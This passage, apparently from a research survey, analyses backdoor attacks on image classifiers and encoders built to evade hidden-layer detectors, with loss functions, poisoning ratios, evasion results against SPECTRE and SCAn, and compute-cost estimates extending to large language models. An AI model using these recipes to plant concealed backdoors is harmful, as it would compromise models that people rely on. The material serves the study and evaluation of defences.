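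DEFEAT was tested against defences of a kind that suits the attack better. Neural attention distillation, for example, retrains a suspect network so that its hidden layers attend to the same parts of an image as those of a teacher network. After 20 epochs of this on ten ImageNet classes, DEFEAT's ASR was still 79.99%, compared with 36.01% for WaNet and 7.48% for BadNets. Without a defence, its ASR was between 98.76% and 99.98% across three datasets and three network designs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The paper gives no results for DEFEAT without the latent penalty, so the learned pattern may account for some of this resistance.

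### Hiding a backdoor in a self-supervised encoder

A self-supervised encoder learns to represent images without labels, for instance by giving two altered copies of a picture similar representations. A customer then trains a small classifier on those representations for their own task. In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who supplies the encoder and does not know the customer's task. The attacker cannot train the network to output a target label, so the backdoor must give triggered images representations similar to those of the target class.

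DSBA trains an encoder and a trigger generator in alternation. One loss term pulls the representations of triggered images towards a reference vector computed from several images of the target class, and keeps clean images close to their representations in an unmodified encoder. Another aims to hide the triggered group:

L_dist = λ₁ · JS(P_clean, P_trig) + λ₂ · ( ‖μ_clean − μ_trig‖² + ‖σ_clean − σ_trig‖² ).

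JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of each group's features. The loss terms partly conflict, because the reference vector pulls the features of all triggered images toward one point, while L_dist pushes them to vary as much as those of the clean images. Wang and colleagues do not restrict the clean images to the target class.

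In nine combinations of training data and later task, DSBA's ASR was between 93.14% and 99.67%, and the customer's clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. WaNet, adapted to the same setting, had an ASR of at most 16.43%. Beatrix, a detector that looks for anomalies in a network's features, was about 97% accurate against an older encoder attack with a visible patch but less than 50% accurate against DSBA.

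It is unclear how much L_dist contributes to that result. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the ASR fell only from 99.67% to 99.51%, and the images looked about the same. They did not measure the hidden representations in this comparison, although the term is supposed to change them. A two-dimensional plot of the full attack shows clean and triggered samples in one cluster, but the plot covers only the directions of greatest variance.

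The four attacks therefore hide different things:

| Attack | What the penalty compares triggered images with | Network it trains | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB | Distribution of clean class scores | Generator | Directions that the last layer ignores, and combinations of scores |
| Zhong and colleagues | Mean of the target class | Both | Spread, since triggered images gather at one point |
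| DEFEAT | The same image without the trigger | Classifier | Distance from clean images of the target class |
| DSBA | Distribution of clean features, plus a target reference | Encoder, with the generator also drawn to the reference | Match with the target class alone |

### Why closeness to the main task makes detection harder

All of these penalties compare hidden representations. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, instead compare the whole task that a backdoored network performs with the task it is supposed to perform. They describe each task as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. In the main task, P, natural images have their proper labels. The backdoor task, Q, also includes triggered images with the target label. The distance between the tasks is

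d(P, Q) = max over h of ( E_P[h(x, y)] − E_Q[h(x, y)] ),

where h can be any function with values between 0 and 1. This is the total variation distance again. It limits detection because h can represent any test applied to one input and its label. If d is 0.02, no such test can flag examples from one task more than two percentage points more often than examples from the other.

The distance depends on three quantities:

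- β is how often triggered images appear relative to their clean originals.
- κ is how many times more probable the originals are than the triggered versions among natural images.
- S measures how differently the backdoored network and a clean network respond to triggered images, from 0 for identical outputs to 1.

A fainter trigger lowers κ, but this does little to bring the tasks closer together if the outputs still differ completely. An attacker has to lower both κ and S to make the tasks close.

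Matching latent representations is not enough on its own to lower S, although Tang and colleagues say this is how WB lowers it. If a stop sign stamped with the trigger gets exactly the representation of a clean speed-limit sign, the backdoored network will confidently classify it as "speed limit" where a clean network classifies it as "stop". S will then be close to 1, and the attack will still be far from the main task. S falls only if the trigger also shifts the clean network's output, or if the backdoored network becomes less confident.

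Their own attack, TSA, works on the outputs directly:

1. Train a clean network.
2. Train a generator whose triggers move images close to the clean network's decision boundary without crossing it.
3. Train a small classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones, and adjust the generator if this classifier does badly, so that the trigger stays easy to learn.
4. Train the backdoored network to prefer the target label only slightly, and keep its outputs on other images close to the clean network's.

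In the third step, the attacker wants the second network to succeed, whereas in adversarial embedding the attacker wants it to fail. TSA's second network takes the images themselves as input, and its success means that the backdoor can be learned from few examples.

### What a complicated trigger costs

Tang and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 that make a model classify images from one class of 5,000 as one other class. The relative distance in the table is d divided by β and by the probability of the images under attack, so its maximum is roughly 1. Trigger size is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of six detectors at telling 200 clean models from 200 backdoored ones, where guessing would score 50%.

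| Attack | Relative distance | κ (approx.) | Trigger size | ASR, 500 poisoned | ASR, 25 poisoned | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.98 | 395 | 2.37 | 99.97% | 38.85% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 1.00 | 45,000 | 5.96 | 98.09% | 20.13% | 98.25% |
| WB | 0.67 | 55 | 2.86 | 83.38% | 7.69% | 86.00% |
| TSA | 0.37 | 21 | 3.13 | 99.85% | 79.07% | 63.25% |

The distances and the results of the best detector put the attacks in nearly the same order, which supports the main argument. Individual detectors do not always follow this order. One that examines the network's weights was 67% accurate against WB but only 53% against the input-aware attack, even though the input-aware attack has the greater distance. SCAn was 70.25% accurate against WB and 74.25% against the input-aware attack, so WB's latent penalty gave it only a small advantage over an attack without one.

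The distances are also less exact than they look. With β = 0.1, the definitions imply a relative distance of at least about 1 − 1/(κβ), which is about 0.8 for WB and just over 0.5 for TSA. The table gives lower values for both, so its figures are more useful as a ranking than as measurements.

Tang and colleagues also try to prove that a small distance limits how well a statistical test can separate hidden representations. As stated, the limit cannot hold for every hidden layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 makes the limit 10,000 times smaller but doesn't change the network's outputs or the test's result. The detection experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

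The input-aware trigger was about 2.5 times the size of the BadNets patch. Tang and colleagues argue that a trigger specific to one image has to carry more information, since the network must learn how the trigger and the image fit together. The larger change also makes triggered images much less like natural ones, which raises κ. Triggers generated for each image can be much smaller, though. The changes Zhong and colleagues made to traffic signs have a length of only about 0.07 on the same scale. Unlike their attack, the input-aware attack requires each trigger to fail on other images, and this requirement may account for much of the extra size.

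With 25 poisoned images, the network learned WB's trigger poorly, and the ASR was 7.69%, about a fifth of the figure for BadNets. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a complicated trigger function and to the effort to keep S low. However, their WB trigger was larger than a limit of 0.01 per value allows. On CIFAR-10, that limit caps the trigger's L2 norm at 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, and theirs was about five times that. The low ASR is therefore evidence about a modified WB trained on few poisoned samples, and does not contradict the 99% that Doan and colleagues report when the attacker fully controls training.

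## Can an attacker who only poisons data suppress the separation?

A poison-only attacker cannot add a latent penalty, so any concealment must come from how ordinary training responds to the altered images. Qi and colleagues showed that this can work with two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which got past four separability-based defences on CIFAR-10. However, the representations of clean and poisoned images did not merge completely, and the attacks have been less reliable on other datasets.

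### Leaving some triggered images with their true labels

The attacker puts triggers on images from every class and divides these images at random. Some get the target label t and plant the backdoor. Qi and colleagues call them payload samples. The others, the regularisation samples, carry a trigger but keep their true label y. The conservatism ratio η sets the proportions:

label = t with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η.

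With η = 0.5, the attacker labels a random half of the stamped stop signs in the training set "speed limit" and the rest "stop".

This mixture works against both causes that Qi and colleagues propose for the separation. If the network responded very strongly to the trigger, it would misclassify the regularisation samples. It also cannot rely on a shortcut from the trigger to the target label, because the same trigger appears with many labels. To fit the data, it has to combine the trigger with details of each image, so the payload samples' representations should keep more of the images' ordinary features.

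A simple calculation shows how much weaker the trigger's effect can become. Suppose the network recognises the true class of a triggered image but cannot tell whether the attacker relabelled it. Its loss is then lowest when the scores of the target class and the true class differ by

s_t − s_y = ln((1 − η) / η).

In an ordinary attack η is 0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps strengthening the response to the trigger. With η = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0, where the two classes tie. With η = 2/3, it is lowest at a gap of −0.69, so the true class stays slightly ahead. A large network can memorise individual labels, so real gaps will differ from these values.

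### Using a stronger trigger after training

A trigger that produces only a tie would often fail in use, so the attacker trains the network with weak triggers and activates the backdoor with a stronger one. Qi and colleagues trace this idea to a 2017 attack that used faint training triggers to escape human inspection.

Adaptive-Blend uses η = 0.5 and blends a picture into each image. The attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image at an opacity of 0.15. At test time, the attacker adds all 16 pieces at an opacity of 0.2. The total amount blended in is then

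0.2 / (0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 2.67

times as large as in training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean stop sign scores 5 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit", and that the trigger's effect is proportional to its strength. The training trigger adds 5 points to "speed limit", which produces a tie. The stronger test trigger adds about 13.3 points, so "speed limit" scores about 8.3 points higher than "stop".

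Adaptive-Patch uses η = 2/3 and four different patches. Each training image gets one patch at an opacity between 20% and 50%, while each test image gets two fully opaque ones.

If every payload sample carried the same trigger pattern, their representations would tend to gather in one place. Using different pieces or patches as training triggers should scatter them, which makes a separate cluster harder to find.

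### Results on CIFAR-10

Both attacks used 150 payload samples. Adaptive-Blend added 150 regularisation samples and Adaptive-Patch added 300, so the attacker altered 0.6% of the training set for Adaptive-Blend and 0.9% for Adaptive-Patch. The victim trained a small network, ResNet-20, in the normal way. All figures except the silhouette scores are percentages.

| Measure | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
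|---|---|---|
| ASR without a defence | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| Payload samples removed by spectral signatures | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Removed by activation clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed by SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 69.0 | 94.8 |
| Silhouette score | 0.107 | 0.086 |

The six ordinary attacks in the same comparison had silhouette scores between 0.26 and 0.47, and SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of their poisoned samples. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the 92.0% that a network reached when trained without poisoned data. After retraining, the attack success rate was at least 62.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 93.1% for Adaptive-Patch, whichever of the four defences the victim used.

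Some separation remained. Spectral signatures discarded 4.5% of clean samples, so the method was still two to three times as likely to remove a payload sample as a clean one. SPECTRE removed no payload samples, probably because it searched the wrong class, since removing 225 images at random from the target class would normally catch six or seven of the 150 payload samples. A defender who knew the target class might have done better.

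The attacks hide much less well from defences that do not search the hidden layers for poisoned training data. Repairing the network with *Neural Cleanse* reduced Adaptive-Patch's ASR to 2.2%, though Adaptive-Blend's remained at 72.4%. STRIP, set to reject 10% of clean inputs, caught 99% of inputs carrying Adaptive-Patch's two opaque patches. When the attacker made those patches partly transparent, STRIP caught only 35%, but the ASR fell to 59.7%. The attacks use a strong test trigger to make up for the regularisation samples, which also makes them easier to detect when the model is in use.

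### What each part contributes, and what it costs

Qi and colleagues removed parts of Adaptive-Blend in turn and tested each version against SPECTRE, always with 150 payload samples.

| Version | ASR | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weak, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularisation samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
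| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Regularisation samples account for more of the concealment, but used alone they reduce the ASR to 52.1%, close to the rate expected from the tie in the earlier calculation. Weaker training triggers recover much of that loss and also make the payload samples harder to find.

Two further tests confirm that the regularisation samples help payload samples evade SPECTRE. When Qi and colleagues used Adaptive-Patch's four patches without regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload samples. When they added regularisation samples to M-Way, an older attack that uses separate pixels as triggers, the share that SPECTRE removed fell from 64.0% to 10.0%. M-Way's ASR without a defence also fell, from 87.7% to 73.8%.

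The cost increases with the number of regularisation samples. These are the results for Adaptive-Blend:

| Regularisation samples | ASR | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

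With 200 regularisation samples, the attacker loses about 15 percentage points of ASR and evades SPECTRE completely. Adding more lowers the ASR further without helping against this defence. In two rows the ASR is higher after the defence than before, although SPECTRE removed no payload samples. That suggests the results vary by several points between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

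### Why TaCT fell short

TaCT had already used cover images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, to make the trigger work only on one source class. Tang and colleagues found that activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to catch 95% of the target classes on German traffic signs, compared with 0% for an ordinary backdoor. On CIFAR-10 it had to flag 21.1%. But SCAn needed to flag only 0.15% of the clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10.

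Qi and colleagues found that a clear gap remained when the victim trained with data augmentation. SPECTRE still removed all of TaCT's payload samples when there were only 100 or 50 of them.

They also gave TaCT the four faint patches from Adaptive-Patch and twice as many cover images as payload samples. SPECTRE still removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of the payload samples, compared with at most 6.0% for Adaptive-Patch. Varied triggers and correct labels are therefore not enough, because it also matters which images keep their labels.

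The likely reason is that TaCT's labels still follow a simple rule, in which any source-class sample with the trigger gets the target label. The payload samples all come from that class and carry the trigger, so the network can represent them as one group. In Qi and colleagues' attacks, payload and regularisation samples come from the same classes, and no such rule distinguishes them.

### The number of samples and the gap that remains

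Regularisation samples hide a backdoor only while there are few payload samples. Qi and colleagues varied the number of payload samples from 50 to 1,000, keeping the ratio of regularisation to payload samples fixed. The defences found many more payload samples when there were 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that the trigger becomes a statistically important pattern, which the network learns strongly despite the regularisation.

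Using very few samples doesn't work well either. Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 18.1% with 50 payload samples, 58.2% with 100 and 76.5% with 150. SPECTRE removed less than 30% of the poisoned samples when there were up to 200 payload samples, so the useful range was fairly narrow, roughly 0.3% to 0.4% of the training set. Adaptive-Patch had a wider range, since it reached an ASR of 75.1% with only 50 payload samples.

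Even at 150 samples, the clean and poisoned representations could still be told apart to some extent. Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the true clean and poisoned labels to find the flat boundary that best separated the two groups, then plotted each sample's distance from that boundary. The groups were much closer together than in the ordinary attacks.

A real defender does not have those labels, so this test shows only that some information remains. It may also overstate the gap. The separator can lie along any direction in a 64-dimensional space, and Qi and colleagues plotted the same samples they used to fit it. With only 150 poisoned samples, part of the gap could be due to chance. Testing the separator on new poisoned samples would show how much of the gap is real.

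They leave open whether a poison-only attack can make the groups fully indistinguishable, and say that attackers who control training have already done so. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than they suggest. Wasserstein Backdoor, for example, reduced the separation between the groups but did not eliminate it.

### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Qi and colleagues repeated the experiments on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. SPECTRE removed all the payload samples from the two ordinary attacks but none from either adaptive attack. The ASR was 60.8% for Adaptive-Blend and 85.7% for Adaptive-Patch. To get these results, they had to use a different blended pattern, make the training patches fully opaque, and raise Adaptive-Patch's payload to 1% of the training set.

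The evidence from German traffic signs is less clear. SPECTRE missed both adaptive attacks, but it also missed ordinary Blend, so its failure is weak evidence about the adaptive design. The spectral signatures defence removed 43.0% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch's. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, it removed 59.3% and 53.3% respectively, while the other three defences found nothing.

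*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested both attacks on four datasets with a larger network, ResNet-18. The table gives the ASR at two poisoning rates.

| Dataset | Adaptive-Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive-Patch, 5% | Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | Adaptive-Blend, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 30.1% | 87.9% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 90.6% |
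| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| Imagenette | 0.6% | 20.2% | 54.4% | 94.9% |

At the lower rate, Adaptive-Patch worked only on CIFAR-10. It failed almost completely on Imagenette, but this does not directly contradict Qi and colleagues, who used more poisoned samples and opaque training patches on that dataset. In Tajalli and colleagues' version, the largest pixel change in a training image averaged only about a third of the full range. Adaptive-Patch evidently needs tuning for each dataset, which is difficult for an attacker who cannot see the victim's network.

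The drop at the higher rate on CIFAR-10 may come from the regularisation samples. If Tajalli and colleagues kept the original proportions, a third of Adaptive-Patch's triggered training images and half of Adaptive-Blend's had the target label. The success rates of 30.1% and 53.9% are close to those shares, so the network may have learned how often the trigger appeared with the target label. This explanation is uncertain because the pattern does not hold on the other datasets.

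The replication supports the claim about concealment on CIFAR-10. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the silhouette score was 0.050 for Adaptive-Patch and 0.149 for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 0.276 for ordinary Blend and 0.355 for BadNets. These scores can't be compared with Qi and colleagues' values because Tajalli and colleagues calculated them after projecting the representations with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data.

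On Tiny ImageNet, Adaptive-Blend scored 0.311 and ordinary Blend scored 0.423, so the relative improvement was much smaller. Adaptive-Patch scored −0.046 on Imagenette, but its ASR there was 0.6%, so it had hardly planted a backdoor that could show up in the hidden layers.

The concealment also covers only the training samples. Tajalli and colleagues measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between the representations of triggered and clean test images. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the distance was 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 2.08 for ordinary Blend. The full-strength trigger therefore moved the representations about as far as it does in an attack that doesn't try to hide the backdoor.

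Other researchers have reused parts of the design. *TED-LaST* (2025) combines correctly labelled samples and weakened training triggers with target labels that vary. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) applies random masking and random opacity to a trigger made of faint stripes. Its detector missed many of the resulting samples, but mostly those with the weakest triggers, which presumably also do the least to plant the backdoor.

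### Triggers optimised on a substitute model

An attacker without access to the victim's network can train a substitute and use it to design a trigger. Tang and colleagues doubted that the substitute would reveal enough about the victim's hidden layers to defeat SCAn. They trained 100 networks on the same traffic-sign data, changing only the random starting weights. SCAn relies on estimates of normal variation, and the differences in these estimates between networks were about as large as the estimates themselves.

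This makes it hard to copy SCAn's measurements from a substitute network, but it does not rule out a trigger that blends in on both networks. Two networks can arrange the same images in a similar pattern along different axes, and their measurements would then differ greatly when compared directly. Tang and colleagues also searched for a trigger by poisoning the data, training a network and running SCAn 10,000 times, but after a month SCAn's score for the target class had not fallen meaningfully.

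A recent attack uses a substitute to make the trigger effective, without trying to match the victim's hidden layers. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, consider a victim who enlarges a small training set with artificial images. The attacker prepares the trigger as follows:

1. Encode a real image into the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and add noise to get z.
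2. Change z to (1 + w) · z + b, with the same w and b for every image.
3. Turn the result back into an image and give it to a frozen substitute classifier.
4. Adjust w and b so that the substitute assigns the target label.

The attacker then adds this change, within a size limit, to about a fifth of the target-class images and keeps their correct labels. The victim trains a new classifier on the enlarged dataset.

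The average ASR on six small datasets was 71.74%, compared with 25.31% for the best earlier attack. It ranged from 39.91% on a set of 196 car models to 98.27% on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. When the victim's architecture differed from the substitute's, the ASR was between 50.0% and 98.2%. Some of this success may not depend on the poisoning, because the trigger is designed to fool a classifier with no backdoor. Xiang and colleagues do not report how often it fools a victim trained on clean data.

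The trigger is a "latent" perturbation of the image generator's representation, not of the victim's hidden layers. The tests of the attack covered *Neural Cleanse*, human inspection and a defence that cleans up images with a generator. None of them shows whether poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the victim's network. Labelling poisoned images correctly doesn't guarantee concealment, since SPECTRE detected the clean-label attack CL.

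Tajalli and colleagues measured hidden-layer separation for Narcissus, an older clean-label attack that also optimises its trigger on a substitute model. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Narcissus had an ASR of 98.9% and a silhouette score of −0.007, lower than Adaptive-Patch's. A trigger designed on another network can therefore leave little visible separation in the victim network, even without regularisation samples. When they poisoned 5% of the dataset, which is half of the target class, the score rose to 0.491, close to the 0.507 they measured for BadNets at the same rate.

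## What do these attacks cost in computation and access?

Attackers who only poison data usually get a lower ASR when they hide the backdoor. Attackers who control training can avoid most of that loss, but they need more computation and much more access. The extra computation can come from more work in each training step or from more steps.

### Counting the work in LIRA's algorithm

One way to measure the extra work is to count passes through the classifier, each of which runs a batch of images through the network and computes the gradients for an update. Ordinary training takes one pass per step, while LIRA's first stage takes five: two for the trial update (one on clean images and one on triggered images), one for the generator's update, and two for the real update. The second stage takes two passes per step.

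For Wasserstein Backdoor (WB), Doan and colleagues used 50 first-stage epochs and 450 second-stage epochs on every dataset except handwritten digits. If WB's steps follow LIRA's algorithm, the total is

50 × 5 + 450 × 2 = 1,150,

where one unit is an epoch of ordinary training. Ordinary training for 500 epochs takes 500 units, so the attack needs about 2.3 times as much work. This is arithmetic from the published algorithm and schedule, not a measured time. The same count gives 2.6 for WB on digits and 2.15 for LIRA's 1,000 epochs.

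The count is based on the assumptions that every pass takes the same amount of computation and that each step uses as many triggered images as clean ones. It leaves out the generator's own computation and WB's latent penalty, which compares triggered images with clean ones and may need another pass in the first stage. That extra pass would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 2.4. The trial update and the real update start from the same weights and use the same clean images, so an efficient program could compute that part once, which would lower the ratio from 2.3 to 2.2.

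Most of the extra computation comes from training on triggered images. Training on equal numbers of clean and triggered images for all 500 epochs would take 1,000 units, and learning the trigger adds only 150. An attacker could cut the total to about 745 units, or 1.5 times ordinary training, by using one triggered image for every ten clean ones in the second stage. It is unclear whether WB would still hide as well.

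The ratio also depends on how long an honest developer would train. Tan and Shokri trained their ordinary backdoored networks for only 100 epochs. WB's 1,150 units would be 11.5 times the work of a clean run of that length.

Doan and colleagues say that LIRA takes almost the same time to train as WaNet for the same number of epochs, but they give no times in hours. Whether this is right depends on how many warped images WaNet adds to each batch. If WaNet only replaces some of the clean images with warped ones, each of its steps takes one pass, and LIRA should take about twice as long to train.

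### Extra epochs and random projections

Adversarial embedding, Tan and Shokri's attack with a discriminator, adds little computation to each training step. The triggered images are already in the training set, and the discriminator has only about 164,000 weights for a representation of 512 numbers, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18 classifier.

These attacks take more computation because they require longer training. Tan and Shokri needed 30 extra epochs against the data filters, which lengthened the baseline run by 30%. Against pruning on VGG with CIFAR-10, they needed 1,000 extra epochs, which made the run 11 times as long. Their pruning-specific penalty took only 30 epochs on the same network and dataset, plus one run of the defence beforehand. Knowing the defence in advance can therefore save an attacker a lot of training.

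Calculating the latent penalty also takes some computation. WB uses one direction per class instead of 1,000 to 10,000 random ones, which reduces the computation for its projections by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but only 5 to 50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

This saving is small compared with the computation needed to run the classifier. Projecting 512 numbers onto 10,000 directions takes about 5 million multiplications per image, whereas running a 32 by 32 image through ResNet-18 once takes about 550 million. Sorting the projected values adds some time, but an attacker could probably still use random directions, which would also detect differences that WB's ten fixed directions miss.

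### Measured running times

The measured times come from simpler attacks, and most are short. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor for object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture. The attack raised peak GPU memory from 8.98 GB to at most 9.30 GB and barely lengthened training. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) reports that optimising triggers took minutes on an A100 GPU, and that the time grew in proportion to the number of poisoned images. Adding a fixed patch or blended picture took almost no time.

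Training times for different attacks can be hard to compare even within one paper. *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* (2022) gives training times of 2,841 seconds for BadNets, 1,109 seconds for another data-poisoning attack and 799 seconds for its own method. BadNets is the simplest of the three attacks but took the longest, so the differences probably depend more on how each network was set up and trained than on how complicated the attack is.

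### Changing only the last layer

The attack in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the training by changing only the last layer of a clean model that the customer already trusts. The attacker presents the change as fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, this layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, and on Tiny ImageNet it has about 409,000.

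The attack uses mode mixtures, which are latent representations that lie between two classes. The attacker:

1. runs the training images through the unchanged feature extractor and records their representations;
2. creates mixtures that are 25% target class and 75% another class, and puts them in place of some of the target class's own representations;
3. retrains the last layer on these representations, which expands the target class's region until it also includes half-and-half mixtures;
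4. searches, for each image used in the attack, for a faint change that moves its representation close to a half-and-half mixture.

The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracies of 95% and 65%. When Zhang and colleagues let BadNets and WaNet change only the last layer, both had an ASR of 14% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that these attacks depend on the feature extractor learning to group triggered images together.

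This method moves much of the computation from training to when the attack is used. A trained generator makes a trigger in one run, but the search in step 4 can take up to 5,000 iterations per batch. That is manageable for an attacker with a few images. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the search could take as many passes as 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, so an evaluator might need more computation to make the triggers than to train the network.

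The backdoor is also easier to find. Activation clustering had an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on Tiny ImageNet, well above the 0 expected from a random split. For BadNets, the indices were 0.74 and 1.00. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial embedding and WB hide better in the hidden layers, but note that they change far more weights. A customer who kept the trusted model can also remove the backdoor completely by restoring the original last layer.

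It is unclear how much the altered layer contributes to the attack. On CIFAR-10, moving an image's representation all the way to the target class took a change 2.3 times as large as moving it to a mixture. But an ordinary adversarial example only has to change the label, which is easier than imitating the target class, so it might succeed on the clean model with a change as small as the one needed to reach the mixture.

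### Would the cost deter an attacker?

For most attackers, access is a bigger obstacle than computation. The table compares the main options, counting ordinary training as one pass per step.

| Attack | Passes per step | Additional training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial embedding | About 1 | 30 or 1,000 epochs | Control of training |
| LIRA and WB | 5, then 2 | None, compared with a clean run of equal length | Control of training |
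| Mode mixture | Last layer only | Retraining of one layer | A trusted model, its full training set and a way to deliver the altered model |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1 | None | 0.6% of the training images |

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks in a shared codebase. Twelve need only poisoned data, and seven, including LIRA, need control of training. The paper lists Marksman under both, which fits its reusable generator, since the attacker does the joint training only once and needs much less access for later attacks.

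The extra computation is unlikely to deter an attacker who already runs the training. Suppose ordinary training takes 10 hours on one GPU. At 2.3 times the work, the attack adds 13 GPU-hours. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, uses cloud prices of roughly $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, so the extra cost would be $13 to $26. A customer might notice a longer wait or a larger bill, but a dishonest provider could avoid both by using more machines and absorbing the cost. Having several providers repeat the training, as Jia and colleagues propose, would hinder the attacker more, because the attacker would no longer have exclusive control over it.

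The attacker may not need to write much software either, because BackdoorBench includes an implementation of LIRA (*attack.LIRA*) that lets the user set the number of epochs for each stage.

### Why evaluation costs more than attacking

Testing defences takes more computation than mounting an attack, because researchers need many backdoored models while an attacker needs only one working backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) reports just under one GPU-hour for a single attack that changes only training labels, and about 2,595 GPU-hours for the paper's experiments. Roughly 90% of the experiments' time went into training about 3,490 victim networks, at around 40 minutes each.

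The experiments in *SoK* were larger still, with 2,798 successful runs that took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half per run. Including preparation and failed runs, the study used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. None of its five attacks uses a latent penalty. The survey also found that only about 5% of 183 defence papers report running times, so a team planning a similar comparison has little information for estimating how much computing it will need.

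The amount of computation that latent-penalty attacks would add to an evaluation of defences depends on whether evaluators can reuse the backdoored models. Suppose a team wants to test 15 defences that inspect finished models, on four combinations of network and dataset, with three repeats of each. With a general penalty such as WB's, the team can train 12 backdoored models and test every defence on them. At 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, this equals about 28 ordinary training runs. If the team instead designs a penalty for each defence, it needs 180 models, or about 414 ordinary runs at the same ratio. Defences that filter the training data also require training a new network after each filtering step.

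Tuning these attacks takes additional runs. Tan and Shokri used a different penalty weight for each of their four combinations of network and dataset, and one combination also needed a different learning rate. An evaluator who tries only one setting may produce a poorly hidden backdoor and overestimate the defence. Wu and colleagues left attacks with many steps or settings out of their benchmark because the results are hard to reproduce. WB isn't among their 20 implementations, but they don't say if this is why.

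### What is unknown for large models

The amount of computation a latent penalty requires on a large language model is unknown. *Pick Your Poison* is a partial guide, although its attack learns which training examples to poison and has no latent penalty. In a small test setting, the attacker fine-tunes and tests a model about 1,500 times, which takes about 76 GPU-hours and costs roughly $75 to $150. In the paper's full-size LLaMA setting, each trial takes about 40 minutes instead of three, so the same number of trials would need about 1,000 GPU-hours.

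Some parts of these attacks would also need more memory or computation on larger models. LIRA's trial update needs a temporary second copy of the classifier's weights, which takes 44 MB for 11 million weights at four bytes each and would take 140 GB for 70 billion weights at two bytes each. WB saves computation by choosing one direction per class, but this would no longer help with a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and often more than 100,000. A generator would also need a different kind of trigger, since text has no equivalent of a tiny change in pixel value.

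An attacker could save computation by fine-tuning a finished model, as Tan and Shokri did with their small classifiers. The attack would then add work only to the fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computation than the original training. But in their pruning results, the number of epochs needed ranged from 30 to 1,000 on the same small network, so the image experiments are a poor basis for estimating how much fine-tuning a large model would need.

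## Which conclusions of earlier defence evaluations do these attacks weaken?

Early tests of separability-based defences encouraged a broader conclusion than the experiments could support. The reasoning has three steps:

1. In every attack tested, poisoned and clean samples formed separate groups in the hidden layers.
2. Backdoors therefore cause separation in general.
3. A defence that detects separation will therefore catch future backdoors.

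Tran and colleagues made nearly all of this argument. They described spectral signatures as a property of "all known backdoor attacks". They also argued that training amplifies a trigger because it is a strong clue to the label, which gave a reason to expect the signatures in other attacks. They concluded that the signatures present "a certain barrier" to anyone designing a new attack. This conclusion was weaker than step 3, however, and they called their work a first step towards a full defence.

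All the attacks they tested stamped a pixel, an X or an L on images from one CIFAR-10 class and relabelled those images as another class. Under their threat model, the attacker can know the victim's network design and training algorithm, but none of these attacks used that knowledge.

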